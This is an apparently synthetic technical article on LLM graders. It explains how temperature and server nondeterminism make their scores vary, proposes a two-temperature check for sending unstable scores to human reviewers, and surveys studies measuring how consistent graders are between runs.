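# Running LLM graders at two temperatures to decide which scores humans should review

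## How an LLM grader produces a score and what temperature changes

To grade text with a large language model (LLM), developers and researchers give it an item, such as a student essay, a benchmark answer or a chatbot's reply to a dangerous request, with instructions for judging it, and take a score from its reply. A model used this way is called a grader or, in many papers, a judge. The same grader can give the same text different scores on different runs. One proposed check uses this variation by grading each item twice, once at a low temperature and once at a high one, and sending it to a human if the two scores are far enough apart. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the model's output is. Whether this check can work depends on how the grader produces its score.

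### What the grader receives and returns

A grading prompt normally contains the item, a rubric and a scale. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a public test of graders, along with its standard prompt. That prompt asks for an integer from 1 to 10 and lists general qualities to weigh, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth. In one variant, they added a sentence suited to the task. For safety items, it told the grader to consider whether the response refuses harmful requests. The grader replies in ordinary text, so a program has to extract the score. Lail and Markham's program took the last integer in the reply and repeated the request if the reply did not end in a number from 1 to 10.

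Other prompts ask for a pass/fail verdict or a preference between two texts. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, distinguish between asking the grader to score both texts and asking it only to name the better one. They ran each prompt twice, swapping the order of the texts, because graders tend to favour a text in a particular position. Prompts can also include a reference answer, and Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) tested this format alongside the others in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Numerical scores for single items suit the two-temperature check best because they show how much two grades differ, while pass/fail verdicts show only whether they differ.

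People use these scores mostly because human scores are slow and expensive to get. Li and colleagues ran 180,000 gradings per model for their main experiment, more than any team of annotators could reasonably have done. Lail and Markham list uses that need just as many scores or need them immediately: training models on preference scores, running test suites to decide whether a new version ships, and monitoring deployed applications for policy violations. Earlier studies cited by Li and colleagues found substantial agreement between graders and human experts, but that is separate from whether a grader gives the same score when it grades the same answer again.

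### From raw scores to a grade

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and temperature enters as a divisor. In the notation of Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, with slightly simplified symbols:

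$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The software then draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead. The formula is undefined at $T = 0$ because it would divide by zero, so software that accepts a temperature of zero usually switches to greedy decoding.

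At $T = 1$, a grader that returns only a number, with each possible score a single token, might give an essay 7 with probability 0.60, 8 with probability 0.25 and 3 with probability 0.15. Dividing the logits by $T$ is equivalent to raising each of these probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to 1, so we can find the distribution at another temperature without the logits. At $T = 0.5$, we square the probabilities to get 0.3600, 0.0625 and 0.0225. Dividing by their sum, 0.445, gives about 0.81 for a score of 7, 0.14 for 8 and 0.05 for 3.

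| Temperature | Score 7 | Score 8 | Score 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 6.94 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 6.65 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 6.37 |

At $T = 1$, a 7 is four times as likely as a 3. At $T = 0.5$ it is sixteen times as likely, and at $T = 2$ it is twice as likely. Temperature never changes the order of the scores, so 7 is always more likely than 8, and 8 is always more likely than 3. Li and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the formula, and expect temperature to affect mainly how much verdicts vary, and to have much less effect on their average accuracy.

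Many interfaces also offer a setting called top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a cutoff and discards the rest. With a cutoff of 0.8 at $T = 1$, the 3 can never appear, because the scores 7 and 8 already have a combined probability of 0.85. Anyone raising the temperature to see a grader's less likely scores would also have to check this setting.

Greedy decoding returns the 7 and discards the other probabilities in the row. Wang and colleagues compared the most probable score with the probability-weighted average (6.65 in the example at $T = 1$) as ways of picking the better of two answers. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, prompts and datasets, partly because whole-number scores often tie. When the grader scored answers one at a time without writing any reasoning, the most probable scores tied on 17% of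 RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. So the discarded probabilities carry information about quality. A single draw at a higher temperature recovers only a little of that information, which is why Lail and Markham call one such sample noisy.

### When the grader writes its reasoning first

Many grading prompts ask for an explanation before the score, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Temperature then applies to every token of the explanation, and the score depends on the explanation the model generates. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a changed token becomes part of the context for all the tokens after it.

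Temperature can change the order of scores when a grader writes comments before scoring. Suppose a grader has a 0.40 probability of starting with an essay's clear structure and giving an 8, a 0.35 probability of starting with the missing sources and giving a 6, and a 0.25 probability of starting with a factual error and also giving a 6. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely opening, so it always returns 8. At $T = 1$, the grader returns 6 in 60% of runs. If the opening is a single token and nothing after it varies, the grader returns 6 in 54% of runs at $T = 0.5$, but 8 in about 58% at $T = 0.25$. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so its score may not be the one the grader gives most often when sampling.

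Two studies reached different results on whether reasoning makes a grader's scores more consistent because they sampled different tokens. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning narrows the spread of scores. For GPT-4o scoring single answers on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a 0-to-1 scale, or from roughly 0.8 to 0.3 of a point on their original nine-point scale. But they generated the reasoning greedily and measured only the spread of the score token that followed. Li and colleagues sampled the reasoning as well, and found that repeated verdicts agreed less often with reasoning than without it in every configuration they tabulated at temperatures of 0.01, 1 and 3. The score is nearly settled once the explanation is written, and much of the variation comes from which explanation the model generates. A grader whose score varies little after one explanation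 may well have given a different score after another.

When a grader writes a long explanation before its verdict, a very high temperature can also leave the second reading with no score. In the study by Li and colleagues, one grader failed to produce a usable verdict in up to 49% of runs at $T = 3$ when it reasoned first.

Some current models reason by default and don't let the user set the temperature, so a two-temperature check won't work on them. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request with a non-default temperature, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. The evidence here for OpenAI's models is weaker because it comes from users' posts on the company's forum. *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message from GPT-5 mini that allows only the default temperature of 1. *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none".

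### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same score

Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so the same prompt should give the same score every time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists LLM grading among the practices that rely on this assumption and shows why it fails on real servers.

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of these sums for each token.

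The order changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the low-level routines on the graphics processor split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identified this as the main cause. It also reported that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one graphics processor, gave exactly the same result each time. The arithmetic is therefore repeatable when the batch stays the same, which counts against a popular earlier explanation that results vary because processor cores finish their work in an unpredictable order.

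The lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The texts were all identical for the first 102 tokens; at the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

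Rounding differences are tiny, so they change a token only when the two leading candidates are almost tied. In the essay example, 7 is more than twice as likely as 8, so rounding won't reverse their order. If the probabilities were 0.451 for 7 and 0.449 for 8, the grader could well return either. A grader that writes 300 tokens of reasoning also has far more chances to hit a near-tie than one that writes a single digit, and one changed word early in the reasoning can lead to a different score.

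Factors other than batching can also make identical requests produce different outputs. One is prefix caching, in which servers store the computation for the opening of a prompt and reuse it. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied its effect by sending every request alone, to rule out batching across requests. Prefix caching is well suited to grading, since thousands of prompts may begin with the same rubric. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites earlier work in which the type and number of graphics processors, and the precision of the stored numbers, changed the output of reasoning models under greedy decoding. Some models also send each token through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies this routing as another source of variation. The same paper reports that, across thousands of completions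 from OpenAI's API with fixed random seeds, differences were sparse and concentrated at a small number of token positions, which fits the near-tie account.

Fixing the problem takes extra computing time. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a job that took 26 seconds with standard software took 42 seconds with the faster of its two deterministic versions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that developers of the serving software SGLang later cut the overhead to about 34%. It also describes *LLM-42* (2026), a method that enforces identical output only for the requests that need it, so the overhead is roughly proportional to the number of those requests. People who run their own models can use these remedies, but customers of a commercial service can't change its servers, so a score they get at temperature zero is still one sample from a distribution, though usually a very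 narrow one.

### Sampling noise and stable error

Sampling noise is variation in a grader's score when it grades the same item again under the same settings. For example, the essay from the table might receive 7, 7, 8, 7 and 3 when graded five times at $T = 1$. A fixed random seed can hide this noise because it repeats the same draw under matched conditions, but it doesn't narrow the distribution of possible scores. Averaging several scores does reduce the noise. In the example, a single score has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, while the mean of eight independent scores has a standard deviation of about 0.6.

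Stable error is a wrong score that the grader gives on almost every run. Lail and Markham mention two known tendencies that can produce it, a preference for longer texts and one for texts in a certain position. Suppose a long, fluent answer deserves a 5 because its conclusion is false, but the grader gives it 9 with probability 0.97 and 8 with probability 0.03. Eight gradings will average very close to 9. Raising the temperature to 2 barely helps, because the grader still gives 9 about 85% of the time and 8 the rest. Any two scores for this answer will differ by at most one point, and both will be at least three points too high.

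Variation between runs does not show which score is right. If the essay in the table contains a plagiarised passage and deserves the 3, then the greedy score of 7 is a stable error at low temperature, and the only visible sign of the error is the occasional 3 at $T = 1$. A second run at $T = 1$ would produce a 3 about one time in seven.

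## The two-temperature check, step by step

The two-temperature check requires one extra request per item, but no reference answer or second model. We have not yet found a published validation of this exact method. The closest study is *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024), which ran graders at five temperatures from 0 to 1.0 to see how temperature affects the variability and reliability of their judgments. The two-temperature check uses that variation to decide which items a human should review.

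### The procedure

1. Fix everything except the temperature: the model version, prompt, rubric, scale and other sampling settings such as top-p. Choose the low temperature, the high temperature and the threshold before grading starts.
2. Grade the item at the low temperature and record the score, $S_{low}$.
3. Grade the item again at the high temperature, in a fresh request that doesn't contain the first score, and record $S_{high}$.
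4. Compute the gap, $|S_{low} - S_{high}|$.
5. If the gap is at least as large as the threshold, send the item to a human, whose score replaces both.
6. Otherwise keep a score, using a rule fixed in advance: the low-temperature score, the high-temperature score or their mean.

The essay in the earlier table gets a 7 at $T = 0$. At $T = 1$, it gets a 7 with probability 0.60, an 8 with probability 0.25, or a 3 with probability 0.15. If the threshold is 2, the essay keeps its machine score when the second reading is an 8, because the gap is 1, but goes to a human when the second reading is a 3, because the gap is 4.

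The software has to send both temperatures explicitly, because a missing setting usually causes no error. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute called its grader without setting a temperature. The provider applied its default of 1.0, and some items near the pass mark got different verdicts in up to about half of 20 identical runs. A two-temperature check with the same bug would compare two scores sampled at 1.0 and label one of them the low-temperature score.

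The low-temperature score is the simplest one to keep in the last step, because in the example it is 7 whether or not the check flags the essay. $S_{high}$ is a random draw, and the check removes some of the possible draws. In the example, every 3 goes to a human, so the remaining high-temperature scores average 7.29, while all draws at $T = 1$ average 6.65. The mean of the two readings has the same problem to a lesser degree, averaging 7.15 among the essays that aren't sent to a human. It is also a poor substitute for the average over the grader's whole distribution that Wang and colleagues tested.

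### Pass/fail verdicts, several criteria and missing scores

With pass/fail verdicts, the two readings either match or don't, so the only useful threshold is any disagreement. A team that wants fewer or more escalations then has to change the high temperature or the number of readings. Converting scores to verdicts also changes which differences count. If the pass mark for the essay is 5, the greedy score of 7 passes, as does an 8, and the check flags the essay only when the second reading is 3, which happens 15% of the time. If the pass mark is 8, 7 and 3 both fail, so the check misses the four-point drop but flags the one-point rise to 8, which happens 25% of the time. This is reasonable if all that matters is whether the essay passes. If the scores themselves matter, it's better to compare them before converting them.

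When a rubric has several criteria, the largest gap on any one criterion can reveal changes that the gap between totals misses. Suppose a grader gives an essay 8 for structure, 4 for evidence and 6 for accuracy at the low temperature, then 5, 7 and 6 at the high one. Both totals are 18, even though two criteria moved by three points. Using the largest gap also flags more items, because each criterion is another chance for a large gap. If each of five criteria had a 5% chance of reaching the threshold, and these chances were independent, the check would flag 23% of items. With ten criteria it would flag 40%. In practice the grader usually gives all the scores in one reply, so they tend to move together and the rate would be somewhat lower. A team can also set a separate threshold for a criterion that matters more, such as whether the graded text contains dangerous instructions.

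Sometimes a reading contains no usable score. The program should never record this as a gap of zero, since that would pass the item without a comparison. It can repeat the request at the same temperature a fixed number of times and escalate the item if every attempt fails. At very high temperatures, retries may still leave many items without a score. One of Li and colleagues' graders had a 49% failure rate at $T = 3$, and at that rate three independent attempts would all fail for about 12% of items. Humans would then review formatting failures, which are weak evidence of whether the grader was unsure of the score.

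It makes sense to test the output format at the high temperature, where failures are more likely, before relying on the check. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) used a similar screening stage. It ran candidate graders at a temperature of 0.5 to see whether their structured output stayed usable, and used a temperature of 0 for all its other tests. Only models and prompts that met the criteria went on to the next stage. For the two-temperature check, missing scores and large gaps should be reported as separate counts, because a better output format may fix the missing scores but won't reduce the gaps.

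### How often the check flags an unstable score

The probability that the check flags an item follows from the grader's score distribution. The figures here are derived from the invented essay example and are not measurements of any real grader.

With a threshold of 2 and a greedy score of 7, only a 3 at the high temperature produces a large enough gap. One reading at $T = 0$ and one at $T = 1$ therefore flag the essay with probability 0.15. Now replace the greedy reading with another draw at $T = 1$. The two draws differ by at least 2 when exactly one of them is a 3, which happens with probability

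$$2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85 = 0.255$$

So two draws at the same high temperature flag this essay 1.7 times as often as the mixed pair, for the same number of requests. The greedy reading never returns the 3, so only the high-temperature draw in the mixed pair can return it.

A higher temperature helps both designs. At $T = 2$, the probability of a 3 is 0.23, so the mixed pair flags the essay 23% of the time, and two draws at $T = 2$ flag it 36% of the time. Raising the low temperature also helps slightly in this example. Readings at $T = 0.5$ and $T = 1$ flag the essay 19% of the time.

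The same reasoning covers any grader whose scores for an item fall into two clusters. Scores inside a cluster differ by less than the threshold, and scores from different clusters differ by at least the threshold. In the example, 7 and 8 form one cluster and 3 forms the other. Let $q$ be the probability that a high-temperature draw lands in the same cluster as the greedy score. Then

$$P(\text{mixed pair flags}) = 1 - q, \qquad P(\text{two high draws flag}) = 2q(1-q)$$

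The second probability is $2q$ times the first. The mixed pair is more sensitive only when $q$ is below one half, meaning the greedy score belongs to the less common cluster.

| $q$, share of high-temperature draws that agree with the greedy score's cluster | Greedy reading and one high draw | Two high draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
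| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

The row for 0.40 matches the earlier example, in which a grader writes comments before scoring. Its greedy score is 8, but it gives a 6 in 60% of runs at $T = 1$. With a threshold of 2, a mixed pair flags that essay 60% of the time, and two draws at $T = 1$ flag it 48% of the time. A low $q$ can also occur when the grader scores without writing comments first. If it gives 7 with probability 0.40, 4 with probability 0.35 and 3 with probability 0.25, the greedy score is 7, but 60% of runs at $T = 1$ give a 3 or 4.

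The best argument for mixing temperatures is that, when a team reports greedy scores, the mixed pair is good at finding items with a low $q$, where most high-temperature draws would differ from the reported score. Two high-temperature draws can show that the grader's scores are split, but not whether the reported score is in the minority. With three or more clusters, the advantage is narrower. Two high-temperature draws agree with probability $\sum_k q_k^2$, where $q_k$ is the probability of cluster $k$, and this sum can't exceed the probability of the largest cluster. So if the greedy score is in the largest cluster, two high-temperature draws flag the item at least as often as the mixed pair, even when that cluster holds less than half of the probability.

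More readings raise the sensitivity. If the check compares the greedy score with five draws at $T = 1$ and flags the essay when any of them is at least two points away, the probability is

$$1 - 0.85^5 \approx 0.56$$

Six draws at $T = 1$, which use the same number of requests, contain a gap of at least 2 with probability 0.62. The mixed design would need fifteen high-temperature draws to flag the essay at least 90% of the time. A single pair will therefore miss most items that have a small chance of a very different score.

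The check will also give inconsistent decisions. Among 1,000 essays with this score distribution, one run would send about 150 to humans. A second run would also send about 150, but only about 23 would be the same essays, even though the low-temperature scores would be identical in both runs. Anyone who has to justify why a human reviewed one student's essay and not another's needs to save the high-temperature readings, because running the check again won't reproduce the decision.

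The extra draws are unnecessary if the grader returns only a number and the interface reveals token probabilities. One request then shows that the scores at least two points from the 7 have a combined probability of 0.15, so a rule that escalates every item above, say, 0.10 would catch this essay every time. This doesn't work when the grader reasons before scoring, because the probabilities at the score token then apply only to the explanation it wrote in that run.

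### How steady the low-temperature reading is

The derivation treats the low-temperature score as fixed, and one small experiment suggests this is nearly true. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a study of flattering or overly agreeable model replies, the grader scored 30 prompt-response pairs five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an item's five scores was 0.07 at $T = 0$, 0.59 at $T = 0.5$ and 1.01 at $T = 1$. The variance of the difference between two independent readings is the sum of their variances, so nearly all the random variation in the gap between a reading at $T = 0$ and one at $T = 1$ comes from the latter. The difference between two readings at $T = 1$ would have a standard deviation of roughly 1.4.

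The same experiment shows that individual scores can get noisier without making the ranking worse. At all three temperatures, the average score had a correlation of about 0.88 with the level of sycophancy the items were built to show. Those averages covered five runs, though, so the result is weaker evidence about the single high-temperature reading used in the check.

Some scores still change at temperature zero. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) repeated the same comparisons at temperature zero and found that safety graders sometimes changed their preference between two responses. It also attributes the changes to near-ties, and recommends repeating and averaging runs for the affected graders. Tamba tested seven borderline items and found that one or two still got unstable verdicts under greedy decoding. If the check works well, items with a near-tie between distant scores would probably reach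 a human anyway, because they also produce many disagreements at a higher temperature. An item with a near-tie between 7 and 8 would not reach a human, but its reported score would change by only one point.

For most items, then, the low-temperature run adds a score that another person can reproduce, which matters when a student appeals a grade or a team compares this month's benchmark results with last month's. When the greedy score is in the majority cluster, using it in place of a second high-temperature draw makes the check somewhat less sensitive. A team that can make three requests per item could report the greedy score and also compare two high-temperature draws with each other and with the greedy score. In the essay example, this flags 28% of runs, slightly more than two high-temperature draws alone.

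### Thresholds for single items and for whole batches

The two-temperature check applies its threshold to each item. Other grading schemes send disagreements to humans only when there are too many across a batch. Zhang (2026) used such a rule in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. Three models had to work out the laws of unfamiliar physical worlds from everyday descriptions, apply them to new situations and then review their own work. Two graders from different providers, a Claude model and a GPT model, independently passed or failed each output. If they disagreed on more than 25% of the outputs for any one world, a human would audit every disagreement before the results were released, and the human's verdict would replace the graders'.

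Zhang fixed the 25% figure before collecting the data. The aim was a limit high enough to absorb random disagreements on borderline outputs and low enough to catch a systematic difference in how the graders read the criteria. All three worlds exceeded it. The audits covered 17, 12 and 18 disagreements on whether the content was correct, and they did not consistently favour one grader:

| World | Disagreements audited | Audit sided with the Claude grader | Audit sided with the GPT grader |
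|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's mechanics | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| Force proportional to velocity | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second | 18 | 12 | 6 |

A team that trusted the GPT grader in every dispute, based on the first row alone, would have been wrong in 10 of 12 disputes about the next world. These are small numbers from one study, but they are a good reason to have humans settle disagreements instead of always trusting the same grader. The study tests disagreement between two models, each at its own settings, so it provides no evidence about gaps between a grader's scores at two temperatures.

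A batch rule and an item rule can send very different numbers of items to human review. Suppose two graders judge 200 outputs. A batch rule with a 25% limit sends no items to humans if the graders disagree on 48, and all 52 if they disagree on 52. An item rule that escalates every disagreement sends 48 and 52. The batch rule saves human time when disagreements stay under the limit, but it leaves those items unresolved. That can be acceptable for a benchmark average, where a few wrong verdicts may make little difference. It is hard to defend for student grades or safety decisions, where each item has its own consequences.

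Batch size also matters because a small batch is more likely to trigger an alarm by chance. If each item has an independent 15% chance of a disagreement, a batch of 20 exceeds a 25% limit about 7% of the time, while a batch of 200 almost never does.

The two-temperature check can use both rules. The item threshold determines which essays a human reads, and the escalation rate for the batch gives an early sign of a broader problem. If the rate jumps from 10% to 40% after a change to the prompt, the new wording may be ambiguous, and reviewing hundreds of essays one by one would be a poor way to find that out. Tamba similarly recommends that evaluation software report disagreement between gradings alongside the scores. Neither rule detects a wrong score that both readings share, so that error stays in the results. The right threshold depends on how harmful missed errors are and how much human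 review costs.

### Which models still accept a temperature setting

Fewer of the leading commercial models now let users change the temperature. According to developers' documentation from the second half of 2026, some models reject the setting, some ignore it, and some accept it only with reasoning turned off.

| Models | What happens to a custom temperature | Can the check run? |
|---|---|---|
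| Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 | The request fails | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | The request can fail | Not reliably |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The documentation implies that it works | Apparently |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI tells developers to remove it | No |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI allows it only with reasoning off | Yes, without reasoning |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | The service ignores it | No, and no error appears |
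| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The model accepts it, but Google advises 1.0 | Yes, with a doubtful low reading |
| Open-weight models such as Qwen3 | The user controls it | Yes |

Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, is affected as well as Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. Anthropic warns in its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) that code written for Haiku 4.5 can fail on Haiku 5.5 if it sends a temperature. Sonnet 4.6 appears to still accept one, but the evidence is indirect. In a note from 3 November, Anthropic warns that Sonnet 4.6's text might lack the company's watermark when a request uses a non-default temperature, which would make little sense if such requests always failed. Using older models is only a temporary solution because developers withdraw them. Anthropic plans to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, on 30 November 2026.

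OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove temperature from requests unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. The guide restricts token probabilities in the same way. So on OpenAI's newest models, the two-temperature check is available only for a grader that doesn't use the model's built-in reasoning. Such a grader may also be able to use the token-probability shortcut.

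Google has deprecated the temperature setting starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and says the change applies to all later Gemini releases. These two models ignore the setting, and future generations will return an error. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives the default as 1.0. For Gemini 3 models that still accept other temperatures, the *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends staying at 1.0, because lower temperatures may cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. This undermines the usual reading of a gap between the two scores, because the low-temperature score might be the faulty one. A team that kept that score whenever the gap was small would be reporting results from a setting Google advises against.

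An ignored temperature setting is worse than a rejected request. After a rejection, the user knows the check can't run, but when the setting is ignored, the program receives two ordinary scores and continues. Which of these happens can depend on how the request reaches the model. Anthropic returns an error when a request to Claude Opus 4.7 includes a custom temperature, but OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, ignores the setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same treatment for Claude Sonnet 5. The problem may not show up in the logs. In Zhang's study, the software recorded the requested temperature of 0 even when a provider didn't offer the setting and the model ran at its default.

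If the temperature setting had no effect in the essay example, the share of flagged runs would rise from 15% to 25.5%. The check might then appear to work better than expected, but the score labelled "low temperature" would be a 3 in 15% of runs. A simple test is to grade a few borderline items ten times each at the low setting. Ten draws for the example essay at $T = 1$ would all return 7 only about 0.6% of the time, so ten identical scores would be good evidence that the setting works for that grader.

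Open-weight models, which users can run themselves, avoid these restrictions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ran two Qwen3 models as graders at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and their average inconsistency barely changed. On the harder set of comparisons, the smaller model's instability score was 0.378 or 0.379 at every temperature. These are averages across a benchmark, so individual scores may still have changed. But they suggest that temperature had little to do with the inconsistencies the study measured, so raising it may not expose them in these models.

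### Two default readings or two levels of reasoning effort

When a model offers only its default temperature, a team can still grade each item twice at that setting. By the derivation above, this pair is more sensitive than one greedy reading paired with one default reading whenever more than half of the grader's default draws agree with its greedy score. The team loses the reproducible greedy score, although averaging several default readings can give a steadier score than a single reading. It also can't raise the temperature to look for rarer scores, so it has to pay for more readings to find them.

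Varying the reasoning effort could also replace varying the temperature, since several developers now offer an effort setting instead of a temperature setting. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* suggests using the thinking level and a fixed output format to control how deterministic the model is, but it doesn't test whether a gap between scores at two thinking levels identifies items that humans should review. The two settings also control different things. Economist Writing Every Day's *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (2026) explains that the thinking level determines how long a model works on its private draft, while temperature determines how random its word choices are. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes effort as the control for the depth, speed and cost of thinking.

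A gap between two effort levels would be harder to interpret than a gap between two temperatures. Suppose a grader at low effort gives a fluent essay a 9 every time, and at high effort detects a false conclusion and gives it a 5 every time. The gap is 4, with no sampling noise at either level. The comparison could be useful here because it would expose an error that repeated readings at low effort would miss. But high effort might also make the grader score every essay one point lower, which would widen many gaps without showing that any essay needs review. A team would first have to grade a sample several times at each level to separate the usual shift between levels from the variation within each one, and then compare the flagged essays with human scores.

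## How much graders' scores vary between runs

Researchers measure sampling noise by sending a grader the same item many times and counting how often the result changes. In Tamba's test of the Japanese safety evaluation tool, described earlier, verdicts on some borderline items disagreed in up to about half of the runs. That is close to the most a pass/fail verdict can vary, because the grader passes the item about as often as it fails it.

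Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. One of these configurations was greedy decoding, under which the verdicts on one or two of the seven borderline items still changed.

All seven items were near the decision boundary, so the results show how unstable borderline cases can be but are weak evidence about safety items in general. Seven items are also too few to estimate a rate. If two out of seven randomly chosen borderline items change verdict, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 4% to 71%.

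### Choosing the better of two answers

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used a wider range of items and more repetitions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini graded answers to 29 tasks in 10 categories at a temperature of 1.0. For each task, each grader picked the better of two answers 50 times and also scored each answer separately 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of the 50 comparisons that differ from the most common verdict. If a grader prefers one answer 43 times and the other 7 times, the flip rate is 14%. The average was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, or 13.6% overall. The medians were lower, at 4% and 6%, because a minority of tasks produced most of the flips. Each grader had 8 tasks (28%) with a flip rate above 20%. One grader had no flips on 8 tasks, and the other had none on 10. The highest rate was 56%, which is possible because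 a tie counted as a third verdict.

The disagreement rate between two readings is higher than the flip rate. If the flip rate is 20%, they differ in 32% of cases, by the earlier formula for two draws. Yagubyan's estimate that roughly one evaluation in seven would change on a rerun is therefore too low.

Some of the flips may come from the order of the answers rather than from sampling noise. Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers between trials, so a grader that always picked the answer shown first would have a flip rate of about 50% even with no randomness in its own output. According to the study, GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer shown first on 21 of the 29 tasks.

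The test at temperature zero, which used 10 trials per task, has the same problem. The average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still flipped on 7 of the 29 tasks, with a rate of 50% on one of them. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, but swapping the order of the answers could produce the same result. Using fewer trials also slightly exaggerates the fall. When two verdicts are equally likely, the expected flip rate is 44% with 50 trials and 38% with 10.

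Li and colleagues left position effects out of their experiment and found much steadier comparisons. They ran each grading ten times and measured how often one run gave the same verdict as the next. These are their results for MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations with human verdicts:

| Task for the grader | Grader | $T = 0.01$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
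| Pick the better answer | Gemma 3 27B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Score each answer | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Score each answer | Gemma 3 27B | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Explain, then score each answer | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Explain, then score each answer | Gemma 3 27B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

At $T = 1$, one grader picked different answers in two runs in only 4% of cases, and the other did so in 1%. Besides the order of the answers, the choice of pairs probably explains much of the difference from Yagubyan's results. Yagubyan paired two strong answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, to make the test demanding. Answers in MT-Bench come from models of quite different strength, so many pairs have an obvious winner.

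Graders were less consistent between runs when they scored the two answers separately than when they compared them directly. Li and colleagues determined the winner from the two separate scores, so a one-point change can turn a tie into a win. The table counts changes of winner, and the scores themselves may have changed more often. Agreement was also slightly lower on harder material. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the graders that scored without explaining agreed with their previous run 82% and 83% of the time at $T = 1$.

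Earlier tests cited by *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had similar results. Graders repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

### Scores on a numerical scale

The two-temperature check compares scores, so the 50 separate scores Yagubyan collected for each answer are more relevant to it than the comparisons. The typical standard deviation of an item's scores was about 0.60 points on the 1-to-10 scale. The intraclass correlation, the share of score variation that comes from differences between items, was about 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini.

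Those correlations look poor mainly because the answers were so similar in quality. Based on the published variances, the answers' true scores had a standard deviation of about 0.67 points, hardly more than the noise. If that standard deviation had been 2 points, the same noise would have given a correlation of about 0.92. Scores this close to 10 also have little room to rise, so the same graders might vary more on mediocre work.

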